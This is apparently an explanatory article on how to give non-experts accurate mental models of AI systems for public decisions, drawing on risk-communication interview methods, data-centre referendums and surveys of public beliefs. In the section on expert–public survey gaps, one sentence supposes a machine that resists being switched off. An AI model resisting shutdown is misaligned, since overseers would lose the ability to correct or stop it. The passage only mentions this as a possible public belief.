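# Explaining AI systems to non-experts for public deliberation: how accurate mental models are built and tested

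## What a mental model is, and what public decisions about AI require of it

Explaining artificial intelligence (AI) for public deliberation means giving people without technical training a picture of an AI system that they can reason with when they judge it as voters, councillors, jurors, patients or benefit claimants. The subject draws on cognitive psychology, risk communication, human-computer interaction and research on democratic deliberation. Its central concept is the mental model, a person's internal picture of how something works, which they use to predict what it will do. Most people who vote on an AI system already have a mental model of it, and the decision depends partly on whether that model is accurate on the points that matter to the decision.

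### Two pictures of one data centre

On 15 December 2026 voters in Mandan, North Dakota, decide whether to ban large data centres, the buildings full of computers on which AI systems run. The measure would prohibit any data centre, or group of them, with an electrical demand of 25 megawatts or more (McCauley, 2026, *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*). It is a response to a plan by the developer Stark Power for a 300-megawatt campus, twelve times that limit. Stark Power projects $526 million in public revenue over twenty years and 210 permanent jobs, according to Bismarck Source's *Mandan Voters Decide on Proposed Data Center Ban* (2026).

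Suppose one voter pictures a data centre as a very large office server room that is clean and dull and pays a lot of tax. That voter expects revenue and jobs with few drawbacks, and rejects the ban. Another voter pictures a factory that never closes, and may well vote for the ban. In *Residents voice concerns over Mandan data center during town hall*, Achterling (2026) reported that the planned Mandan campus would generate its own power from natural gas and stand a short distance from three schools, and that residents feared constant noise.

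Each picture leaves out something that could change the vote, though neither is false. The voter who pictures a server room leaves out the gas plant beside it, and the voter who pictures a factory leaves out the taxes it would pay and the sound walls the developer promises. Both voters may also be wrong about what the ballot does. If the ban were rejected, the campus would still have to pass the city's planning process. A resident who would accept the project under strict conditions might vote for the ban only because they believe a "no" vote approves the project.

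### Mental models and folk theories

The Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed in 1943 that the mind holds small-scale models of reality and uses them to anticipate events and decide what to do. Such a model need not look like what it represents. *Reasoning about possibilities* recounts Craik's example of Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of shafts and gears that forecasts the tides without resembling the earth, the moon or the sea.

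Two books published in 1983, both called *Mental Models*, used the term differently. For the psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird, a mental model was a temporary representation in working memory that a person uses to reason about an immediate problem. The book that Dedre Gentner and Albert Stevens edited dealt with lasting beliefs about particular things, such as heat, electricity or falling objects. Gentner (2002), in *Mental Models, Psychology of*, defines a mental model in this second sense as a representation of a domain that supports understanding, reasoning and prediction. Public decisions depend mostly on lasting beliefs, since voters bring their ideas about computers and power stations to the polling place.

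In *Some Observations on Mental Models*, the design researcher Donald Norman distinguishes the conceptual model, which engineers and teachers devise to represent a system accurately, from the mental model that a person forms of it. A briefing paper for jurors sets out a conceptual model, but the jurors' mental models may be quite different, and finding out takes interviews or observation. Norman watched people use pocket calculators and found their mental models incomplete, unstable and without firm boundaries. Many pressed the clear button several times on machines that did not need it, because one cautious rule then worked for every calculator they owned. The lack of firm boundaries is a particular hazard with AI, because the same name covers both a chatbot and a formula that scores job-seekers, and people who know one may attribute its properties to the other.

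A person must also be able to run a mental model, which means using it to work out what a system would do in a new situation. The US National Research Council's report *Mental Models in Human-Computer Interaction* contrasts a mental model with a memorised sequence of steps, which is enough for a familiar task but useless for a new one. Slogans have much the same limitation. A juror who can repeat that a system "learns from data" but has no idea what would follow if the data were ten years old does not have a mental model of the system.

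A folk theory is an informal, often partial explanation that people use to make sense of a technology. In *Two theories of home heat control*, Kempton (1987) called these explanations "folk" because a social group shares them and picks them up from everyday life, and "theories" because they apply across many situations and guide behaviour. Kempton found two folk theories in interviews about home heating. In the feedback theory, a thermostat sets a target temperature and the furnace runs at a constant rate until the house reaches it. Most household systems work this way. In the valve theory, the thermostat works like a gas pedal, so a higher setting heats the house faster. Kempton estimated that between 25% and 50% of Americans held the valve theory.

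The terms "mental model" and "folk theory" overlap. A mental model is usually one person's working picture of one system. Folk theories are broader and can include beliefs about motives, such as the belief that a company built its product to work against its users.

### What a picture can leave out

Drivers know that one pedal speeds the car up and another slows it down, that stopping takes longer on ice, and that the fuel runs out. Most could not describe what happens inside the engine, and they do not need to in order to drive. Norman argues in *The Design of Everyday Things* that a conceptual model need not be complete, or even accurate, as long as it is useful. Drivers, mechanics and designers hold different models of the brakes in an electric car, and each group's model suits its work.

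Norman adds that a simplified model is useful only while its assumptions hold. For example, files that appear on a laptop screen may be stored on a distant machine. Thinking of them as stored on the laptop works well until the connection drops, but then that model can't explain why saving has stopped working.

Explanations of AI can also safely omit the internals, at least for some purposes. In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) showed 1,250 people social media feeds ordered by one of 25 algorithms, with no information about how it worked, and asked which of two new posts the algorithm would rank higher. People predicted well when the algorithm followed a single familiar concept and applied it roughly as they would themselves. This was true even for algorithms built on large language models, the systems behind chatbots.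 When one of those conditions failed, accuracy fell to near chance, even for an algorithm that only counted words. So systems are often hard to predict for reasons other than technical complexity. But the study tested only whether people could predict how posts would be ranked. Public decisions tend to depend on larger effects, such as how a feed changes a town's politics, and a person can predict the ranking without knowing those effects.

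### Training, running and deploying

A little technical background is still necessary, because some common mistakes come from treating separate things as one. A system designed for Austria's public employment agency is simple enough to show the parts. According to *Better Together?* (Schmude, Koesten and colleagues, 2024), a private company built it to estimate job-seekers' chances of finding work from details such as age, education, nationality and work history. The agency never used it live, and the project went on hold in 2021 after privacy objections.

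Its central part is a trained model, here a type of formula called logistic regression. The formula multiplies each detail in a person's record by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability between 0 and 1. During training, a computer sets the weights by adjusting them until the formula's outputs fit what happened to past job-seekers as closely as possible. Running the model means putting a new person's record through the finished formula, which doesn't change the weights. If employers in the old records turned away older applicants, the formula will give older applicants lower scores, whatever its designers intended.

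Large language models go through the same two stages at a far larger scale. Training adjusts billions of weights to make the model good at predicting the next fragment of text, and further rounds push it towards helpful answers. Running the model on a question, or query, means passing the text through those weights repeatedly, producing a fragment of the answer each time. Training costs a lot before anyone uses the model, while the total cost of running it grows with every use. A chatbot does not retrain itself during a conversation, although the company may keep the conversation and train a later version on it.

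The deployed system is the product people use, made up of a trained model and its instructions, tools, stored data and filters. A council's chatbot might combine a model bought from a developer with written instructions, a search through the council's own documents and a filter that blocks certain requests. Changing the instructions, search or filter can change the answers even if the model stays the same, so good results for the model alone are not enough to predict how the chatbot will behave. Office rules also matter, such as the Austrian design's rule that counsellors could overrule a score if they gave a reason.

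A system's type of output also matters. A classifier sorts cases into fixed categories, often using a score like the Austrian one, to decide for example whether a scan shows a tumour or a claim looks suspicious. Its mistakes can be counted if someone later establishes the truth. A system that writes text has no fixed list of possible outputs, and its answers can be partly right, or correct but misleading. When a system acts, for example by sending messages or changing records, a mistake may take effect before anyone has seen it.

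### When a simplification is good enough

Every explanation leaves something out, so judging a simplification by its effect on the decision at hand is more workable than judging it by its completeness. A simplification is good enough if people who rely on it would reach the same conclusion as they would from a fuller account, given the same values. If they would reach a different conclusion, it is misleading, even if every statement in it is true.

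"Conclusion" has to include any conditions people would attach, because approval with safeguards differs from unconditional approval. The standard also has to hold for people with different priorities. A summary of the Mandan project that omits noise may be harmless to a resident who cares only about taxes but mislead one who lives next door. Where experts disagree about the consequences, the fuller account includes that disagreement, so a simplification that hides it can fail the standard.

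Some evidence from experimental psychology supports judging a simplification by the task it is used for. Gentner and Gentner (1983), in *Flowing waters or teeming crowds*, studied two common analogies for electricity. In one, current flows through a wire like water through a pipe. In the other, current is a crowd moving through a hall, and a resistor is a gate. People who thought of current as water made better predictions about combinations of batteries, while people who thought of it as a crowd did better on combinations of resistors, so which analogy is better depends on the circuit.

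The thermostat is a similar case. Kempton thought the valve theory might work well for people in everyday use. Gentner points out that households that follow it by constantly adjusting the thermostat burn a great deal of extra fuel. Both can be right, because keeping warm and cutting the heating bill are separate decisions.

The same holds for single sentences about AI. "One question to a chatbot uses very little electricity" is good enough for a resident deciding whether to get help with a letter. A fuller account would include cooling and a share of the electricity used in training, but it would almost certainly not change the resident's decision. For a voter in Mandan the sentence is misleading, because a 300-megawatt data-centre campus affects its neighbours through its total electricity use.

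Knowing that a counsellor can overrule the score is enough to answer who formally makes the decision about a job-seeker. It is not enough for a panel deciding whether the score will affect who gets support. Counsellors using the Austrian system would have had to give a reason, possibly in writing, for disagreeing with the score but not for agreeing with it, which gives a busy counsellor some reason to agree.

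News reports can fail the test as well. In November 2026 voters in Harwood, another North Dakota town, rejected a ballot measure by 325 votes to 105. *‘Like being hit between the eyes with a sledgehammer’* (Rogelberg, 2026) presented the town as the only one of 45 to side with data centres. That is accurate enough for a reader keeping a national tally, but a Mandan voter would learn little from it about whether people living near a data centre are content. *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers* (Greenwood, 2026) explains that the measure would have required independent technical review and a public hearing for large future projects. It would not have affected the data centre already under construction, and the mayor has disputed that the vote was a simple referendum on data centres.

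### What deliberation adds

Much of the older research on mental models concerns people who use the system they are trying to understand, and using it corrects their mistakes. Norman observed that people keep adjusting a mental model until it gives workable results. A citizen who helps decide whether an employment agency should score job-seekers may never see a score, and so may have no experience that would correct a wrong model. The correction then has to come from the explanation or from the other participants.

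Citizens in this position also decide for others. The Austrian score would have mattered most to the unemployed, so a citizen with a secure job has to imagine how it would affect someone with a patchy employment record. Understanding how the employment office uses the score may help with this more than understanding the formula.

People who deliberate about AI also have to argue for their views. Drawing on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, Schmude and colleagues describe deliberation as an exchange of reasons that aims to solve a problem, where the reasons rest on a shared understanding of reality and are open to challenge. A private hunch is enough for operating a thermostat, but a juror has to put the hunch into words that others can test. This may expose inconsistencies between explanations, which can go unnoticed for years if nobody asks about both at once. Gentner, for example, describes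 novices who explain a drying towel one way and a drying puddle another way, without seeing that both are evaporation.

Organisers have developed several forums for this kind of work:

- A citizens' jury is a small group of residents, chosen to reflect the population, who hear evidence, deliberate and report conclusions.
- A citizens' assembly applies the same idea to a larger group, often a hundred people or so, who usually meet over several weekends and vote on recommendations.
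- A deliberative poll surveys a random sample of people before and after they read briefing material, discuss it in small groups and question experts, and it reports how their opinions changed without asking them to agree.

A referendum such as Mandan's lets far more people decide, but it does not guarantee that any of them hears the evidence first.

### Can citizens leave the facts to experts?

A sceptic could object that all this asks too much, because citizens are there to supply values and experts can supply the facts. Engineers would say what the data centre will do, and residents would say whether they like it. This objection is partly right. Jurors don't need to check the weights in a regression formula, and they would probably do it badly.

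People mostly value consequences, but a ballot paper lists options. Konya, Turan and colleagues (2023), in *Deliberative Technology for Alignment*, describe a person's will as a set of considered preferences among possible futures. Even a complete set of such preferences does not determine a vote without beliefs about which option leads to which future. Similarly, *The Infrastructure Divide* (2026) summarises earlier studies as showing that people's acceptance of data centres depends on the benefits and drawbacks they perceive. When those perceptions change, people can change their verdict even if their values stay the same.

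Lee Fleischer, a Mandan resident whom Achterling interviewed, wanted Stark Power to pay upfront for roads and other public works in case the project failed. His demand reflects a common value, that the town should not be left with the bill. But a person would think to make it only if their mental model of the project included the possibility that it stops halfway. An expert could estimate how likely that is, but someone has to raise the question first.

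The division of labour also depends on having experts whom everyone accepts. In Mandan, many of the circulating figures come from the developer. Its website listed about 150 permanent jobs in August, and by November its figure was 210. Fleischer asked for a definite amount of tax revenue instead of the company's estimates of economic benefit. Residents can leave the calculation to someone else, but they need to understand enough to know which calculation they want and who has an interest in the answer.

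## Finding out what people already believe: the interview method from risk communication

Anyone explaining a data centre or a scoring system to residents needs to know what they already think about it. The best-developed way to find out is the mental models approach. M. Granger Morgan, Baruch Fischhoff, Ann Bostrom and Cynthia Atman developed it in the early 1990s, mostly at Carnegie Mellon University, for risks such as radon in houses. Its basic rule is that a communication should concentrate on what people need to know but do not yet know (Morgan, Fischhoff and colleagues, 2001, *Our Mental Models Approach*). In the researchers' experience, communicators tend to ask technical experts what the public should hear and then pass the draft around the office for approval.

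Professional experience is a weak guide to which explanations of risk will work. Morgan (1997), in *Public Perception, Understanding, and Values*, describes a test of advice that three leading specialists in risk communication wrote for chemical plant managers. The specialists had read the literature closely and supplied 14 sample passages illustrating good and bad ways of comparing risks. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon then asked several groups of Americans to judge the passages. The groups' judgements did not correlate with the specialists' predictions.

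An opinion poll is a poor first step too, because respondents pick up ideas from the questions. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) commissioned a poll in which people rated the seriousness of each hazard on a long, alarming list. Hazardous waste sites ranked as the public's greatest fear. When researchers in a later study asked people to list risks themselves, participants in the pilot named unemployment, failing love affairs and eternal damnation. Even after the researchers limited the question to health, safety and the environment, people mentioned traditional pollutants more often than exotic ones.

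The mental models approach therefore puts interviews before the survey. Authors divide up the work differently, but it comes to six steps:

1. Draw an expert model of the decision.
2. Hold open-ended interviews with members of the audience.
3. Code their answers against the expert model.
4. Use a questionnaire to estimate how common each belief is.
5. Draft the message.
6. Test it on the audience and revise it.

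### Drawing the expert model

An expert model is a diagram of the factors that bear on a decision and how they affect one another. It is usually an influence diagram, in which the factors are nodes joined by arrows. Kara Morgan and Fischhoff (2023) explain in *Mental Models for Scientists Communicating With the Public* that an arrow means that knowing one factor should change a prediction of the other. For example, an arrow runs from a patient's age to severe COVID-19. The arrow does not mean that anything flows from one node to the next, and it does not show how strong the influence is.

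Radon, a radioactive gas that seeps out of the ground into houses and raises the risk of lung cancer, is a small example. In a diagram of the risk, arrows run from "radon in the soil", "cracks in the foundation" and "ventilation" to "radon level indoors". That level and "hours spent at home" both point to "exposure", and "exposure" and "smoking" both point to "risk of lung cancer". Decisions usually go in rectangles and other factors in ovals, so "repair the house" is a rectangle with arrows to the cracks and the ventilation. A reader can trace the arrows back from the cancer risk to find everything that could change it, or forward from the repair to see what it can achieve.

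The easiest way to draw such a diagram is to start with the outcomes people care about and work backwards. For each possible arrow, the person drawing the diagram asks an expert, "If you learned this, would you change your forecast of that?" and omits the arrow if the answer is no. Factors that could not change anyone's decision can also be omitted, even if they interest specialists.

Morgan, Fischhoff and colleagues (2001), in *Mental Models Interviews*, advise finishing most of the diagram before designing the interviews, because the diagram determines which topics to cover. Kara Morgan and Fischhoff start a little earlier, by asking members of the audience about their goals and options. This seems wise for public decisions, because experts may otherwise diagram a choice that nobody faces.

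Using the diagram as the standard makes the large assumption that the experts are right. Bostrom (1997), in *Risk Perceptions*, cites a survey in which life scientists judged nuclear power and radioactive waste to be riskier than other scientists did, and university scientists saw greater risks than scientists who worked as business consultants. Even experts who agree on every probability can disagree about the risk if some look at the worst outcome and others at the average loss.

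Experts may also leave out a whole option. Comparisons between coal and nuclear power in the 1970s, as the US National Academies point out, ignored the possibility of slowing the growth in energy demand. In Kenya, food-safety experts could not see why farmers rejected a disinfectant dip for poultry carcasses. According to Kara Morgan and Fischhoff, the experts did not know that shoppers avoided disinfected carcasses for fear of the chemicals. The remedy is to treat the diagram as a draft, adding factors that come up in interviews and recruiting people who know about them, whether scientists or local residents.

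AI raises a further difficulty because its experts disagree about a great deal. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks using the Delphi method. In this method, experts answer anonymously over several rounds, read one another's reasons and may revise their ratings. The rounds help to separate real disagreement from confusion over definitions. But the study mostly reports averages, such as a 21.5% chance that dangerous AI capabilities will cause a catastrophe within five years. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have imagined different causal pathways to the same level of harm.

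An influence diagram can show where experts disagree. If they disagree about whether one factor affects another, the arrow can be a dashed line with a note of each side's reasons. If they agree on the arrow but not on the facts behind it, the arrow stays solid and the node shows a range. For example, two economists might both accept that demand for AI determines how long a data centre stays busy, but make opposite forecasts of that demand. Both methods let a citizens' jury see the dispute and keep an interviewer from marking a resident wrong for agreeing with a minority of experts.

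### Interviewing without planting ideas

Morgan and colleagues want the interviewer to get people to talk as much as possible while introducing as few new ideas and terms as possible. Their radon interviews began with "Tell me about radon." If someone said radon came in through the basement, the interviewer repeated this and asked to hear more. The interviewer waited until the person had nothing left to add before supplying a little information and asking about each stage of exposure and its effects.

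Interviews about a system that scores job-seekers could follow the same order. The interviewer might open with "Tell me how the employment office decides who gets extra help." If the person mentions a computer, the interviewer follows up with "You said a computer is involved. Can you tell me more about that?" Specific questions, such as what information goes into a score and what a counsellor does with it, come last. An interviewer who begins with "Are you worried that the algorithm is biased?" has told the person that there is an algorithm and that it might be biased, and can no longer find out whether the person already had either idea.

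It is hard to interview people about a risk without giving them information about it. For the first radon interviews, Morgan's team sent engineering graduate students. Within minutes, most interviewees realised that the students knew a lot about radon and began questioning them instead. The team then hired a public health nurse and trained her to repeat back only what people had already said, much as ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, turned its users' statements into questions. For the same reason, a council might avoid using its own engineers, and especially the developer's staff, as interviewers.

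Morgan found that new ideas become rare after about 20 interviews, provided that the audience is reasonably well defined. A town whose farmers and commuters live very different lives may need more. Even 20 interviews produce many pages of transcripts, and the cost is a serious objection for a small council. The council can save money by borrowing an expert model from a town that has faced a similar proposal and correcting it for local conditions. Another town's interviews are harder to reuse, because the council needs to find out what its own residents think.

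### Coding the answers

Coding means going through the transcripts and matching each statement to the expert model. It sorts what people said, or failed to say, into five groups:

- **Correct beliefs** match a node or an arrow in the diagram, such as the belief that radon enters through the basement.
- **Missing links** are factors or arrows that matter to the decision but are absent from a person's account. A smoker may know that radon causes cancer without realising that smoking makes radon more dangerous.
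- **Misconceptions** contradict the diagram, such as the belief that radon contaminates a house permanently.
- **Vague or peripheral beliefs** are too general to place ("it's bad for you") or have no bearing on the choice ("it's one of the noble gases").
- **Lay concerns** matter to the decision but are missing from the experts' diagram, such as a homeowner's worry about what to tell a buyer.

Missing links need the most care, because people leave out things they know. Someone who says nothing about ventilation may find it too obvious to mention, which is why the specific prompts at the end of the interview matter. It also helps to have two people code the same transcripts separately and compare results. When several residents share the same apparent misconception, the coders should first check the diagram for errors.

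Interviews about climate change in the early 1990s show that a gap in people's understanding can matter more than a false belief. People told Morgan's team that global warming was bad and very likely, but few connected it specifically to carbon dioxide and energy use. They also confused it with the thinning of the ozone layer, and many blamed aerosol cans or pollution in general. The team then gave a questionnaire to 177 mostly well-educated people. Most did not understand that carbon dioxide would be the main cause of any significant warming or that it came chiefly from burning fossil fuels. People who don't understand this might care a great deal about the climate and still vote for a measure that does little to help it.

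### From the interviews to a tested message

Interviews show which beliefs exist but give little evidence of how common they are. While studying public beliefs about power lines, Morgan's team met someone who thought that radiation leaked from nuclear power stations, travelled along the lines and dripped onto the people below. The researchers feared they had a serious problem, but later studies showed that few people shared the idea. Without a questionnaire, they might have devoted half a leaflet to correcting it.

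The questionnaire turns beliefs from the interviews into statements that people can mark as true or false. Allowing answers such as "maybe true" and "don't know" helps separate a firm misconception from a guess. The wording is difficult to get right. In the power-line research, questions had to be in everyday language but precise enough for every physicist to give the same answer. Words like "learn" and "decide" cause the same problem in questions about AI.

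The radon questionnaires showed that about a third of Americans believed radon contaminated a house permanently and that nothing could be done. The belief was wrong but sensible, since people had heard of long-lived nuclear waste and of pesticides that linger for years. Nobody had told them that radon's decay products are short-lived, so a house stops being dangerous once the gas stops building up.

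The EPA did not know about this belief when it mailed out hundreds of thousands of copies of its first guide, which advised householders to test their homes. Someone who thinks the contamination is permanent could rationally decide not to test, because a bad result would leave them with no remedy and the dilemma of whether to tell a buyer. For the advice to make sense, householders also needed to know that they could fix the problem. More detail about radioactivity would not have helped. Morgan's team briefed the agency at length, and Morgan judged the guide's second edition to be much better.

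The draft then goes to members of the audience. In a think-aloud test, a person reads it and says whatever comes to mind, which shows where the text is confusing, has the wrong tone or omits something the reader was looking for. In *Evaluating Risk Communications*, Bostrom and colleagues (1994) combined think-aloud testing with problem-solving questions and a true-false test. Morgan reported that every evaluation his team had run turned up important problems. Even a few think-aloud sessions are better than having colleagues review the draft.

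### Whether these messages work better than ordinary ones

The most thorough attempt to answer this is a review by Boase, White and colleagues (2017), *Evaluating the Mental Models Approach to Developing a Risk Communication*. Their February 2014 search found more than 100 articles that applied the approach, but 90 of these did not produce a message. Only 12 studies that met their criteria had tested a message. All 12 reported an improvement on at least one measure, usually knowledge. Boase and colleagues did not calculate an average effect size, which would mean little because the studies differ so much.

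The 12 out of 12 result is weaker evidence than it seems. Four of the studies had no separate control message, so they compared formats with one another or people before and after reading, or checked whether people scored above 50%. Another gave its control group nothing to read. Only five studies assigned people to messages at random.

Three of the randomised trials compared the new message with an ordinary brochure on the same subject, and their results were mixed:

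- Bostrom and colleagues found that students learned more about radon from brochures based on the mental models approach than from an existing one.
- Vogt and Schaefer tested two brochures about contraception on young women in Germany. Both improved knowledge, but neither did better than the other on knowledge, attitudes or intentions.
- Downs and colleagues gave adolescent girls in American cities an interactive video about sexual health, a book or a brochure. The video taught them no more than the other materials did. Yet girls in the control groups were twice as likely to have a diagnosis of a sexually transmitted disease at follow-up.

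The video's impressive advantage over the book may have come from its format, since both contained the same information. The German trial also fits badly with the idea that all 12 studies favoured the approach, because its result is more fairly described as "no worse than the alternative".

Boase and colleagues point out further reasons for caution. Researchers often wrote both the message and the test, which makes it easier for the message's readers to score well. Only four studies tested the message on the people it was meant for. Journals are also less likely to publish disappointing results. Since the studies rarely explained how the control message was designed, they cannot show whether a quicker method would have done nearly as well.

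On this evidence, the approach works well for finding out what a message should cover, but how much better the finished message will be than a competent one written without it is unclear. A council with a small budget could reasonably spend it on interviews and a few think-aloud tests, and worry less about following every step.

Explaining a system will not necessarily win people over. *Knowledge's Role in Lay Risk Perception* (Johnson, 1993) looked at studies of what people knew about radiation and whether they supported nuclear facilities. In about half of the studies, people who knew more were more supportive. The others found no difference, or found that opponents knew more. Better-informed residents may well reject a data centre, and that would not mean the explanation had failed.

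### A worked example: a proposed data centre

Suppose a developer wants to build a data centre in Aldwick, an invented town. The council can refuse, approve the project or approve it with conditions that it has the power to enforce. It asks a power engineer, a water engineer, a planning lawyer and the town's finance officer to draw an expert model. A real model would have more nodes, but a small one might contain these arrows:

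| From | To | Do the experts agree? |
|---|---|---|
| Permit conditions | Noise at nearby homes | Yes |
| Permit conditions | Cooling design | Yes |
| Cooling design | Water taken from the town supply | Yes |
| Cooling design | Electricity demand | Yes |
| Electricity demand | New power lines and substations | Yes |
| New power lines and substations | Household electricity bills | No, they disagree about how much of the cost will reach households |
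| Backup generators | Noise and air quality at nearby homes | Yes |
| Future demand for AI | Years the site stays in use | Yes, but their forecasts of demand differ widely |
| Years the site stays in use | Tax revenue | Yes |

The council's interviewer then talks to 20 residents, beginning with "Tell me about the data centre." Here are five statements from the transcripts, all of them invented, with their coding:

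| Invented statement | Code | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "They'll need new power lines for it, and somebody has to pay for those." | Correct belief | It follows the arrow from electricity demand to new lines and raises the question of who pays. |
| "I know it needs water for the cooling. The electricity is a separate issue." | Missing link | The cooling design affects both, and a design that saves water may use more electricity. |
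| "Once they've got their permit, nobody can tell them to keep the noise down." | Misconception | The council can set a noise limit and enforce it. |
| "It's just bad for the environment, all of that." | Vague belief | It could refer to water, exhaust fumes, carbon emissions or something else. |
| "What if the batteries catch fire? Our fire crew is eleven volunteers." | Lay concern | The experts left out the fire service. |

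After the remark about the fire crew, the council adds a node for fire risk to the expert model, because data centres keep large banks of batteries for power cuts. It draws an arrow to that node from the fire crew's training and equipment, and asks the fire chief to join the experts. The interviewer should have asked the person who made the vague statement what they had in mind. If that is still unclear from the transcript, the council can use the questionnaire to ask separately about water, air and emissions.

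The misconception about the permit resembles the one about radon. A resident who thinks no one can control the noise sees only two options, putting up with it or opposing the project. If the questionnaire showed that 45% of residents believe this (another invented figure), the brief should correct it near the top, well before an error that only a handful of people make.

The two-page brief for Aldwick has to do the following:

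- Explain that the council can refuse, approve or approve with conditions, and give a noise limit as an example of a condition it can enforce.
- Name the proposed cooling design and give its water and electricity use side by side, along with those of the main alternative.
- Confirm that the project needs new power lines, say who pays under the current agreement, and set out why the experts disagree about the effect on household bills.
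- Replace "the environment" with particular effects, including water use, generator exhaust and emissions from the power supply.
- Describe the fire risk, the crew's present equipment and who would pay for anything more.
- Show how much tax the town would receive if the site closed early as well as if it stayed open for decades.

The list leaves out how a language model works because nothing in the expert model depends on it. If a jury were considering whether the council should use a chatbot to answer questions about benefits, the expert model would be different, and how the chatbot works might well matter. A few residents should read the brief aloud before the council prints it. The second item is the most likely to need rewriting, since readers have to keep two quantities in mind for two designs.

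### What comparisons of experts and the public on AI have measured

Several research teams have compared what experts and ordinary people think about AI, but few recorded the beliefs that would help to write such a brief. Those are causal beliefs, about what leads to what, as opposed to attitudes such as trust, worry and approval.

Ho and Goh (2025), in *Explicating multiple dimensions of public's and technology developers' mental models*, came closest to capturing causal beliefs. They held seven focus groups in Singapore with drivers, non-drivers and technology developers, and mapped what each type of participant saw as the risks and benefits of AI in autonomous vehicles. Participants' beliefs concerned the technology itself and the environmental, economic, personal and societal consequences of using it. Drivers, non-drivers and developers all saw benefits in future transport services that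 use such vehicles, but they differed notably in their beliefs about risks, both in the technology and in its effects on society. Because focus group participants hear one another's ideas, it is harder to tell what each person believed beforehand.

Jensen, Theofanos and colleagues (2024), in *Reflection of Its Creators*, interviewed 25 members of the American public and 20 AI experts individually. They began by asking what came to mind when interviewees heard the term "artificial intelligence". Some later questions covered what AI does well or badly, but most were about trust, comfort, hopes and worries. Both groups talked a good deal about what separates AI from human beings and about the ethics of the people who make and use it. Jensen and colleagues concluded that the two groups saw AI in similar ways but described it slightly differently. The findings are mostly about attitudes and associations,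 with some beliefs about what AI can do. Since 20 of the 25 members of the public had at least a bachelor's degree and none was over 60, the similarity may not extend to the whole population.

The survey by Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025), *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, was much larger and dealt with attitudes and expectations. It appeared in a journal in 2026 as *Charting the AI perception gap*. The survey used 71 short scenarios, such as "AI creates many jobs" and "AI considers humans as a threat". Each participant rated a random 15 for likelihood, risk, benefit and overall value. The analysis covered 1,100 members of the German public (1,110 in the preprint's abstract) and 119 academic experts, most working in Germany.

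On a scale from −100 to +100, the public's average rating for risk was +35, compared with +19 for the experts. For benefit, the public's rating was −5 and the experts' was +15. Both groups rated the overall value of the scenarios below zero, though the experts' rating was only slightly negative. Perceived benefit counted about three times as much as perceived risk in the experts' overall judgements, and about twice as much in the public's.

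These ratings show where opinions differ but not why. The public considered a loss of human control over AI more likely than the experts did. Some of those people may have imagined a machine that resists being switched off, while others may have pictured officials who approve whatever a computer recommends. The two groups would need quite different explanations, but a rating scale cannot distinguish them. Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* has the same limitation despite its size. According to Rossi's *When experts and the public see AI differently* (2026), it surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 experts and compared their opinions about AI's likely effects.

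Surveys like these can still help an organiser decide which use of AI to ask about first. Brauner and colleagues found that experts and the public broadly agreed about AI in medical diagnosis but disagreed about AI that decides legal cases or makes political decisions. A town that can afford only one round of interviews might therefore learn more by asking about AI in the courts than about AI that reads medical scans.

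## What people think AI systems do, and how slogans and metaphors shape it

Most surveys about AI ask how people feel about it, but a few have asked what people think a chatbot does when it answers a question. In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, a think tank in Washington, and the firm Tavern Research put that question to 2,301 American adults. They published the full dataset, and Mishra (2026), in *How do people think AI works?*, analysed the answers:

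| What AI is doing when it responds | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Looking up the exact answer in a database | 45% |
| Guessing which words should come next, from patterns it learned | 28% |
| Following a script of prewritten responses | 21% |
| Relaying an answer that a person writes in the background | 6% |

Guessing the next words is the most accurate of the four answers. Regular users of AI did no better than everyone else, with 27% choosing it and 44% choosing the database. The survey also asked how AI systems learn to write. 39% of respondents correctly said that the systems read huge amounts of text, while 33% thought programmers wrote down rules. Frequent users did better on this question. Using a chatbot may not help with the other question because an answer the system found looks the same on the screen as one it composed.

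The 45% figure may overstate how many people hold a mistaken picture of AI. The four shares add up to 100%, so respondents apparently had no "don't know" option, and people with no picture at all may have chosen the most familiar option. The "looking up" answer is also partly true of many products, which search the web or a set of documents before replying, so anyone thinking of such a product had a good reason to choose it. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 5,119 American adults that year, found that six in ten read the AI summaries at the top of search results and about four in ten used chatbots to search for information.

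They would be wrong about the word "exact". A search product finds pages and adds their text to the user's question. The language model then writes a new answer, which may not match the pages. *Puzzled By ChatGPT?* (2026) presents a jigsaw puzzle for teaching people about AI. Its card headed "ChatGPT is not a database" explains that the model itself cannot look anything up, and that although some products add a search from outside, the model's answer does not necessarily agree with the search result.

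Mishra worries that people who picture a database will trust chatbots too much. This is plausible, but people can picture a database and still expect it to contain mistakes, and another survey suggests that most people do expect errors from AI. Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 2,519 American adults in October 2025. Only 8.6% agreed that an AI connected to the internet never makes things up, and 74% agreed that even a definitive answer might be wrong. In the Searchlight data, by contrast, only 51% knew what it means for AI to "hallucinate", and Mishra takes this as a sign that half the public does not know AI can invent things. But that question partly tests knowledge of jargon. Someone who guessed that the word meant forming images in the mind, as 21% did, may still know that chatbots get things wrong.

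A newer survey shows that people's confidence in their understanding of AI reveals little about their knowledge. For *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge*, researchers led by a team at Rutgers University asked 5,154 American adults in July and August 2026 whether 12 statements about AI were accurate. The average score was 48%, although 59% of respondents said they understood the basics of how AI works. Daily users averaged 49%, although 82% of them said they understood the basics. The survey cannot show whether using AI makes people overconfident or confident people use it more. Either way, an organiser who wants well-informed participants should not select them by asking how well they understand AI or how often they use it.

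People also picture different things when they hear the word "AI". In Pew Research Center's *What do Americans think AI is?* (2026), 29% of respondents named chatbots as the first technology that came to mind, 8% named robots or science fiction, and 3% named search engines. Residents who hear that "an AI system" will check benefit claims may therefore picture a chatbot, even if the system is a scoring formula.

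### How each belief distorts a decision

Suppose Aldwick, the invented town with the data-centre proposal, is also considering a chatbot to answer questions about benefits. Residents who picture the chatbot differently will want different rules for it.

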